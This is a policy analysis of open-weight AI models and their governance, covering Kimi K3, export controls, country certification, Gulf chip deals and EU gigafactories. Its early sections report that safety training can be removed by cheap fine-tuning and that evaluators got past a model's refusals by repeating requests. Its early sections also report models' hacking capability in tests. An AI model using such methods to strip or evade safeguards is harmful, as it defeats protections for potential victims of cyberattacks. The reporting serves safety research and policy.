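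Memory is the tighter constraint, because the chips have to hold the whole file. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight of its newest chips. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more, presumably for services with many users. Few people can afford even eight, but the rental company Vast.ai offers the same class of hardware on demand, according to its guide *Kimi K3*. The American rule of November 2026 would hardly interfere, since 64 B200s are less than a fifth of its limit for Chinese customers. Smaller models run on a good home computer. According to its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

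### Removing the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can remove that behaviour with further training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Abungu and colleagues had already argued that cheap alteration could make poorer countries matter to AI governance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of published text models altered specifically to disable safeguards.

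Sometimes a model's safeguards are weak to begin with. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because training a model further on harmless data may erode them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). If the original developer publishes a fix, it reaches only users who choose to install it.

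Safety training can be removed from closed models too. Qi and colleagues undid that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But OpenAI can close an account or end the service, whereas Meta can't recall copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded.

Before release, developers can make a model harder to alter for dangerous uses by filtering its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models protected only after training. Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of training meant to undo them. Filtering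 probably works less well against hacking, because a model learns much of that skill from ordinary programming material.

### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the leading open models were on average four months behind the leading closed ones. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October. By contrast, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found open models falling further behind when it tested DeepSeek V4 in the spring. These studies used different tests, so they don't settle whether the gap is closing.

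AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way in. In 41 tests based on flaws in Chrome's software, K3 never took full control of a target, whereas the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not block any of these attempts.

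In December 2026 AISI reported that two newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened network with no planted way in, succeeding in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could do the same by about the middle of 2027, and its developer could not stop users from removing its safeguards.

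### What attackers have done with them

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers connected automated security-testing tools to cheap open models, or to commercial models through illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or disabled services.

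These attacks have changed in speed, cost and persistence, but the NCSC found no new kinds of flaw behind them. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools search for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly try weak passwords, and some, such as Artex and Cairn, are free to download.

Open models are only one way for attackers to get AI. In its warning, the NCSC named illegal resellers as an alternative, but didn't say how many attackers used each. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, a closed product. But an attacker who runs a model himself has no account for a company to block, and states value that independence too. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

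Tests suggest that harder attacks are possible with open models. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes for Firefox to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open model, which turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim.

### China's draft export controls

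China is home to the leading developers of open-weight models, so its rules on release matter most. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold. The draft would ban exports outright for models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

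China's draft export controls exclude technology that has already been openly released, so people abroad can keep downloading K3. New open-source work would get automatic licences, which let an export proceed once the company has registered it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet. The consultation ended on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

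The commerce ministry justified the proposal partly by citing the risk that criminals or armed groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets. If that is right, officials may readily approve a dangerous model that reveals no secrets. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

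The draft would make it harder for companies to escape regulation by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review. The draft would require an export licence for a similar sale even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

### Does one country's release undo the others' limits?

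Critics of open release argue that one permissive country can defeat everyone else's precautions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week.

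Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anthropic's monitoring of its own customers could therefore keep that level of hacking ability from a determined attacker for only about four months. The delay still helps somewhat, because defenders with access to closed models can find and fix flaws first. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

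Gomes (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where officials see less of what they do. Poorer countries would lose most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Open models let the other countries adapt a system to local needs without training their own.

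Adoption data partly support him. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Users who lost access to American models would now have alternatives. Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

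His evidence that restriction reduces safety is weaker. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The first concerns hardware and the second workplace rules, so neither shows what happens when a government stops a developer from publishing weights. Smugglers can't sell unpublished weights unless someone steals them from the developer first. His argument is strongest when a similar model is already public elsewhere, and in that case his critics also expect one country's limits to fail.

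### Putting the controls in the chips

Gomes would leave the weights open and supervise the machines that run them. He builds on FlexHEG, a proposal to seal AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that checks how people use the chips. His first three rules would require chips to keep a signed record of every training run above a set size, restrict each copy of a frontier model to approved hardware, and make chips check in with a licensing authority at intervals or lose some of their abilities. Development banks, bilateral agreements or special funds would pay for trials in public health, farming and education, and regional bodies such as the African Union would carry out the checks.

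The trials could give poorer countries hardware and trained inspectors together. But the rules would not cover the problem he starts from. He criticises the EU's rules because removing safeguards takes too little computation to reach their thresholds. His own training rule has the same gap because altering K3 would take roughly thirty million times less computation than the largest Chinese training runs. He also lists limits on the computing power of unapproved jobs, but a limit low enough to cover an eight-chip machine would burden thousands of legitimate users.

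He admits that older chips would keep working without the controls for years. Home computers would too, and K3's weights are already on private disks that no licensing authority can reach. He also acknowledges that governments could use the controls to watch researchers or cut off rivals, and would require several parties to approve any shutdown. The proposal is more promising for very large training runs than for models already in circulation.

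### Where a model is released and where it is used

Weak oversight matters more where a developer releases a dangerous model than where somebody uses it. Before release, officials can find the company and the file, have experts test the model and demand changes to the training data, whereas afterwards they would have to find every user. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Moonshot's K3 on 23 July, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. They could measure the model's hacking ability but had no power to delay the release. Only China had direct authority over Moonshot, which went on to release the weights.

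The country where a model is used matters more for crimes that need no advanced model, such as guessing passwords or running a romance scam. A gang without open models could buy stolen access to closed ones, so arresting the gang does more good than restricting a model's release. Many users of open models also lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so police have fewer people to pursue.

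Very few countries have developers whose releases could give attackers abilities they lack. The most important are China and the United States, neither of which is a weak state. In 2024 a US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised officials to build the capacity to monitor them and act if models became more capable. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework still leaves out open models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low enough to cover the largest Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe. However, under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes notes that removing safeguards is far too small a change to qualify.

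## Certifying countries and putting conditions on chips

The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't make another government supervise the data centres on its own territory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to press for this supervision together. An international body would inspect countries rather than companies and certify those that regulate AI properly. Certified countries would refuse AI-related trade with the others.

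The proposal leaves out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and harder to achieve.

### How certification would work

Governments would agree on minimum standards for models capable enough to threaten public safety. They would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to keep the standards current and check whether each country meets them. National regulators would oversee the companies.

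Trager and colleagues sketch rules that those regulators might enforce. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations and would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure in advance. Companies that train such models would also need a licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need one too, and they would have to account for every chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models and turn away any without a licence.

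The threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's, looks low in 2026. INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips in Indonesia could perform that many operations in about six days. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold as training methods improved.

The IAIO would check whether a country's laws match the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them, so a country with a complete set of laws could still fail. A government without enough specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the government would have to impose any penalties itself.

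Certified countries would then admit an AI product only if certified countries had supervised every stage of its development, including training. They could also stop exporting chips and models to uncertified countries.

States often fail to punish rule-breakers because each hopes others will bear the burden. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certificate. But if one of the largest markets left the scheme, others might follow.

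World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination between countries but allow exceptions for safety and national security. Trager and colleagues think bans based on agreed international standards would probably qualify if they reduced the risks and no milder measure would be enough.

Unlike rules tied to sales, certification would cover events before a sale, such as the theft of a model or a dangerous internal test. It would also conflict with open release, because if members restricted exports of frontier models, developers in those countries could no longer publish the weights.

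### A country that loses its certificate

Suppose a certified country with an annual economic output of $400 billion hosts a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips. The country's AI regulator has six employees. A foreign developer rents the chips and trains a large model without a licence, and the data centre's operator does not report it. IAIO auditors later find that the regulator has never inspected the site. The government promises to fix this, misses the deadline and loses its certificate.

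The foreign developer can no longer sell the model in member countries, even if its head office is in one of them. The data centre can't buy new chips, but its existing chips keep working, so the operator feels the loss gradually over several years.

A local start-up that sells translation software abroad also loses its foreign customers, although it broke no rule. A carmaker that used local AI to design a part may have to prove to foreign customs officials that the part is acceptable. These companies have good reason to press their government to hire inspectors, and the scheme depends on their doing so.

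The ban would hardly affect a developer that never meant to sell the model. A criminal group could copy the file out of the country before the auditors arrived.

Customs officials would also struggle to tell where a model came from, just as Getty struggled with Stable Diffusion. Certification would help by making the seller show licence records from a certified country, though a dishonest seller might forge them. Forestry has a similar problem because certified timber looks like any other timber, so auditors check every company that handles the wood between the forest and the shop. AI auditors would need reliable records from every data centre used in training.

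### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. National authorities enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar all of a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the standards. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so rival powers share this safety regime.

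Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft, navigation and training also made flying safer, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from auditing countries. Trager and colleagues credit much of the direct effect to national regulators, airlines and airports working together.

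The regime also helps countries that fail. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved it.

In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and ports can detain or refuse ships registered in states that fall short. This gives owners who register ships in lax states a reason to care about those states' reputations. Trager and colleagues do not estimate how much the inspections have improved safety, so shipping supports their proposal mainly by showing how such pressure works.

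An uncertified chatbot doesn't have to pass through a port or airport, so governments would have to rely on app stores, payment companies and internet providers to keep it out.

### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and judges how well countries apply them. Its "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. Its "black list" names those that are not cooperating, and FATF asks other states to take measures against them. Being on the grey list does not itself ban transactions, but banks may cut ties with customers in a listed country to avoid the cost and risk of checking them.

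*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. It estimated that gray-listing a country reduced its capital inflows, meaning foreign investment and lending, by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found effects ranging from little or none to a fall of about 15 percent in inflows to banks.

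Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing and found a smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Banks may already have reacted during the evaluation that precedes the listing, so the full cost of a bad assessment is probably higher than their estimate.

If losing an AI certificate had a similar effect, the country in the example would lose $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion of inflows a quarter on the lower estimate, or $7.6 billion on the higher one. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries regained only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows after leaving the list, because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. On the lower estimate, the country would therefore still receive about $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion less a quarter after regaining its certificate.

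The comparison is loose, since money laundering affects a country's whole financial system and AI may be a small part of its trade. But certification would impose formal bans rather than only making banks wary, as the grey list does.

These losses show that a public label can hurt a country, but they don't show that it reduces crime. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they acknowledge that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure this effect, but they cite research suggesting that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments adopt the required rules but change little in practice. FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more emphasis on whether the rules work.

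Cambodia and Myanmar were on the grey list in February 2021, yet large scam compounds were operating in both countries two years later. The listing may have limited some money laundering, but Cambodia did not begin its national campaign against the compounds until 2025.

### Does the label punish poverty?

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite research linking grey-listing to lower aid and less lending from international institutions. A poor country could therefore lose money that might have paid for the inspectors it lacks.

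An AI certificate could be even harder to obtain. Most governments in the World Internet Conference's study lacked stable resources of their own for implementing AI rules, and the study's sample excluded most of the poorest countries. If the IAIO applied a strict test of capacity, most countries could fail at first.

Trager and colleagues answer that shared monitoring would cost a small country less than building its own agency. The IAIO could also lend it experts. This would help a willing government if somebody paid for the service, but the country would still need honest police and courts.

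A fairer version would ask less of countries with less to supervise. A country without a data centre above the licensing threshold can't host a large training run, so the IAIO could give it a simple certificate and check only that it had not received large shipments of chips. Officials would need to inspect data centres only once the country had one above the threshold. The IAIO could also give countries a long warning period, with technical help, before members stopped trading with them.

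### Would the United States and China accept inspection?

The two countries with the leading frontier developers would have to let outsiders judge their regulation. Both may fear that inspectors would pass technical secrets to a rival. To reduce this fear, Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators inspect the laboratories while the IAIO examines the regulators. But IAIO staff would still need some knowledge of the newest training methods to write useful standards.

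The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem when governments gave it secret intelligence about nuclear sites. The agency limited access to a few staff, who signed confidentiality agreements. Trager and colleagues suggest similar rules for the IAIO, but expect that states with leading developers would still sometimes refuse to share information.

The nuclear comparison also shows how powerful states can exempt themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers supported this because they all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. In AI, the United States and China are competing with each other and have less reason to agree.

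As of early December 2026, the United States would probably fail the proposed test because no federal law requires developers to obtain licences. Members would then have to refuse the American models their own companies use, and probably Chinese ones too if China did not join. Few governments would agree to that. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI and, if necessary, starting with a smaller club. A club without the United States or China could set common standards but would find it hard to enforce them through trade.

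Checking a rival's compliance would be difficult even if both countries agreed to inspections. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI development. Cloud companies' records and electricity use can already help reveal large training runs. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

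A treaty between rivals would need stronger tools, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips that count calculations. Ansari cites estimates that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in 2026, they would come into general use between about 2031 and 2034.

### American chips in the Gulf

The United States already sets conditions on AI trade with other countries, but it does so alone. In 2024, when American companies were planning large data centres in the Gulf, officials and researchers worried that China could steal models trained there or obtain chips through the region. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described one proposal at the time to share computing power with countries that accepted security conditions.

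The United Arab Emirates now has the most generous terms in the Gulf. In July 2026 BIS, the US export-control agency, moved the country into a group that includes close American allies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that advanced chips still need an export licence unless the recipient is on an approved list:

| Recipient in the Emirates | Terms for advanced chips |
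|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42, a state-backed AI company, and its cloud division, Core42 | No licence needed for 270 days |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS approves them for the list |

The approval for G42 and Core42 runs out on 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). By then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for renewed approval. The rule doesn't specify whether becoming a U.S. company means registering in a US state, moving headquarters or selling a majority stake. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a requirement.

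If G42 became an American company, the United States could claim authority over it based on its nationality as well as its chips. That would make it easier to apply a future American safety law to G42's work in Abu Dhabi. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company.

In return, the Emirates promised to match their investment in data centres at home with investment in American ones, and to prevent the diversion and misuse of US technology. The agreement also reflects a military alliance, as the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the new status partly by the Emirates' support for Operation Epic Fury (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

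### What officials check

When a company in the Emirates applies for approval, BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, the company's ability to follow export rules, and its record of doing so. According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 says it runs its chips under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance framework approved under American guidelines.

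Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, besides its checks on data centres' customers, the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for advanced chips sent to the Emirates unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities. Ansari points out that export controls alone do not let officials verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, so they depend heavily on companies' records.

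The same rule removed two measures that could have supported stricter conditions. One was a programme that gave foreign data centres easier access to chips if they met security standards in advance. The other was an unenforced control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

The published conditions are about keeping chips and computing power away from China and other adversaries. None of them covers the safety of AI development. They do not require G42 to test models for dangerous capabilities, report large training runs or admit outside evaluators. American officials may have obtained private assurances about safety.

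This gap matters because the agreement covers so much computing power. It reportedly lets the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). If those were B200s running at the speed assumed earlier, G42's share for one year could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. A company could therefore train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi with full American approval but without an American safety test. Emirati authorities could require a test, but their guidelines on controlling advanced AI are not binding.

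American companies' data centres there raise a different problem, because the host government has some influence over the sites even though the companies' models remain under whatever rules apply to the companies at home. War is also a risk. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's facilities in the Emirates, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

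Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status in July. Transformer reported that in 2024 it was limiting its dealings with Chinese firms to reassure Washington, and G42 said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers. Those concessions show that access to chips can change what governments and companies do. The United States could use the same leverage to demand safety tests, and a rule limited to very large training runs would not affect most customers. But the United States would be asking the Gulf to accept duties that federal law does not impose on American developers.

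### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year deadline

Governments have begun to discuss common standards, but not trade penalties for countries that ignore them. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards.

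The tests are to cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a common archive. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability rules for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes these commitments.

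*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the declaration, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. Signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak. The declaration also does not provide for audits of countries, but a common method of testing would be a useful first step towards the standards that Trager and colleagues want.

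At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

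The next day the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that AI companies should face the same accountability as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists two UN bodies he wants governments to use, neither of which certifies countries. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel provides them with the same evidence.

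A year could be enough to negotiate an agreement. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But they largely agreed on what they wanted from civil aviation, whereas AI companies and governments disagree even about whether to slow development. Guterres can't compel any government to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

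## Public money for data centres at home

A government that does not want to wait for an international agreement can pay for computing power on its own territory. This could make havens rarer. Developers who can get enough chips at home have less reason to rent them in a country without rules, and a government that pays for the chips can set conditions on what people train with them.

The European Union plans to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very large models. Officials say the plan is meant to make Europe more competitive and less dependent on foreign technology, so any effect on havens would be a by-product.

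### What the EU is buying

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European states jointly buy supercomputing capacity, opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run the sites. The table gives each site's terms from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with chip numbers in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| | Medium site | Large site |
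|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, not yet approved | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. Together, the EU and national governments will buy computing time over five years, with payments starting only when a site is ready to operate. The consortium has to finance the construction itself. EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and the EU will contribute at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment.

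The European Commission advertises more than €30 billion, with €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors, DW reported. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and a further €4 billion depends on its next budget, which starts in 2028. Eighteen of the 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion between them, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a Politico report. The other nine pledged nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

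No consortium had won a contract by early December 2026. Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the large sites have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027. They will have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites, so the first large sites may not run until the second half of 2028.

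Until then, European researchers and start-ups can use 19 smaller "AI factories", which are part of a €2.6 billion programme. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, slightly fewer than a medium gigafactory must have when it opens.

### Who may use the machines

The governments will pass on their computing time to scientists, public administrations and small companies, which will also get software platforms for building models and ready-made AI services. For an exceptionally demanding job, such as training a large general-purpose model, governments can ask the operator to reserve a single block of chips.

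The consortium can sell the remaining time to customers anywhere in the world. Large customers, including American cloud companies, may take a block of chips and resell it to their own clients.

A rough calculation suggests governments will be minority customers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can earn nearly $200 million a month. EuroHPC JU expects a large site to need 20 to 50 megawatts in its first phase, so it might earn $2.4 billion to $6 billion over five years at that rate. The minimum public purchase of €400 million (about $450 million) would buy 8 to 19 percent of its output. The share would be larger if prices fell.

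Governments will have some say over the rest. The operator must screen every request for access, including requests for chips that a cloud company resells. If a customer from outside the EU might raise concerns about Europe's security or strategic interests, a Public Governance Body must approve the agreement first. This could affect a company such as Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer that sought chips in Europe, unless it rented through a European company that hid the connection.

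### Safety conditions

The screening is mainly about the customer and much less about the model, a limitation it shares with the American rule of November 2026. The minimum requirements for a gigafactory do not oblige users to test models for dangerous capabilities or tell officials about large training runs. Operators must offer some safety services, such as filters and auditing tools, but customers can choose whether to use them.

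The project must comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act's exemption for research and development leaves a gap here too. A company could train a model in a gigafactory, use it only outside Europe and perhaps have no obligations to the AI Office.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 40,000 of them would reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, in about a week, and the American FRONTIER Act's threshold, 10²⁶, in about ten weeks.

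The contracts with the winning consortia could still fill the gap by requiring customers to report large training runs and pause dangerous ones, as Abungu and colleagues proposed for government supercomputers. A customer who needs most of the machine has to negotiate with the operator, who can then ask for test results. The Public Governance Body is already due to monitor the types of users a site serves and can suggest further checks.

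Such conditions would make the gigafactories less attractive than ordinary data centres nearby, which can rent out chips without those conditions. The EU could avoid this by imposing the same reporting duty on every large data centre in Europe, which would not require subsidising any of them.

### What decides where companies build

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a financial model of data centres in ten countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, calculated what a 100-megawatt site would be worth over twelve years, taking account of construction, chips, electricity, taxes and the time it takes to open. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion, they then changed one factor at a time:

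| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Speed matters most because a delayed data centre ties up its owners' capital without earning anything. Cheaper land or labour makes little difference, since chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the investment and cost much the same everywhere. The researchers estimate that getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

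The Emirates and the United States therefore rank as the best places to build, and Germany as the worst. AI law doesn't explain this ranking, although neither of the top two has a binding law that makes developers test frontier models and Germany is subject to the AI Act. Germany's electricity grid is congested, whereas Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. The ranking leaves out the war in the Gulf. If the war delayed construction by a year, the Emirates could fall to sixth place.

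Phillips-Robins and colleagues used mostly public data and consider their figures tentative. The order of importance is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The gigafactory timetable looks optimistic compared with these estimates. Winners must open their sites within 18 months, less than half the usual time in Germany. In Poland, which wants to host a gigafactory, a data centre takes about 49 months on average, including 25 months waiting for permits, appeals and other official decisions, according to a trade association quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*. Consortia could meet the deadline only with sites that already have land, permits and a grid connection. The tender favours these bidders by awarding points for land, permits and power supply.

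The subsidy is also small compared with the cost of delay. Building in Germany takes 18 months longer than in the United States, and Carnegie estimates that a delay that long would cost a 50-megawatt site about $410 million. Governments will pay a large gigafactory $450 million in its first phase, but the operator has to provide computing time in return, so its profit from the deal will be much less than that.

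Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments not to spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry. They recommend speeding up permits and grid connections, and reserving the fast track for companies that accept conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements. A government could add safety conditions, such as a duty to report large training runs. This would give it leverage over private data centres at little public expense, but only if it could shorten the wait for permits and grid connections.

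### Do stricter data laws drive data centres away?

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied another influence on where data centres are located, laws that limit sending personal data abroad. They scored each country's law from 0, for no limits, to 6, for requiring official approval of every transfer. They used a language model to read the laws, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 20 in a random sample. By 2024, 71 of the 158 countries had laws that scored 4 or above, making them at least as strict as Europe's GDPR.

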